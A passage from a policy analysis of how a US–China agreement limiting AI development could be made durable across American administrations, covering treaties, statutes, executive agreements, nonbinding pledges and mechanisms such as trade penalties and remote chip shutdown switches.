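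Treaties nevertheless tend to last longer than comparable agreements approved by both houses of Congress. Nyarko found this in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which studied 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012. One explanation is that a president who spends months persuading two thirds of the Senate must be serious about the agreement. But some agreements end early because negotiators wanted them to be short, and Koremenos (2019) disputes Nyarko's use of lifespan to measure commitment.

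Limits on AI might last longer if Congress also wrote them into American law, because a president who left the agreement would still need Congress to repeal them. Suppose a hostile president would try to end the limits 80% of the time, and Congress would go along with 30% of those attempts. The chance of repeal in a hostile term would then be 24%. If half of all terms were hostile, the limits would survive four terms about 60% of the time, compared with 13% without the law. The president could still enforce the law weakly, though, and once the agreement no longer restrained China, many of the law's supporters might want to repeal it.

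Congress could also restrict the president's right to leave an agreement. In 2018 the Justice Department argued that Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement without Congress because no law prevented it, which implies that Congress could pass a law that did. No court has settled the question. Congress can also weaken an agreement by passing a law that conflicts with it. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that a later law can override a treaty inside the United States, although the country would then be breaking its promise to other countries.

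An executive agreement would be much quicker than a treaty, but a president needs authority from Congress to impose most new duties on private companies. If the agreement also limited military AI, it could conflict with a law that requires a treaty or further legislation for any militarily significant limit on American weapons (govinfo's *Policy formulation*). The Senate has insisted that such limits be submitted as treaties. However, *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), a Justice Department opinion, found that Congress could authorise a president to change even an arms control treaty without a two-thirds Senate vote.

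Voluntary pledges are the easiest to make, and Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow binding ones. Trump and Xi Jinping promised in November to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A later president could drop a promise that vague without anyone being sure it had ended.

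Few members of Congress have asked for a binding limit so far. In September 2026, 17 senators urged Trump to agree with China on common safety tests and consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). All 17 were Democrats. The superintelligence ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would be a domestic law enforced by a new federal department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). If Democrats passed the ban alone, a Republican majority could later try to repeal it.

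### How a partner could protect itself

A government that doubted American promises could start with steps that would still be useful if the United States later left. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would then tell each other about major training runs and later negotiate limits while jointly testing ways to verify them. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers narrow cooperation on the worst dangers more likely than a sweeping agreement to slow AI.

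Once limits were in force, China could keep its chips, engineers and power supplies ready so that it wouldn't be left behind if the United States restarted. But if both countries did the same, they would be only months from a new race, and each would have more reason to fear the other's next leader.

Trade threats could also help an agreement survive a change of party. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Either country could also promise in advance to impose such restrictions if the other withdrew. China's promise would give American exporters a reason to oppose withdrawal, whichever party held the presidency.

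Scher and colleagues describe stronger methods that they left out of their draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its large chip clusters. Chips could instead need regular electronic permission from several governments to keep working, so a country that left the agreement would soon be unable to use them. The two countries could also put important data centers in a third country, which could seize them if either withdrew.

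Any of these arrangements would lower *w*, because a hostile president would lose computing power by leaving, but it would also make the agreement much harder to approve. American senators would have to give China the power to switch off American data centers, and both countries would worry that hackers could do the same.
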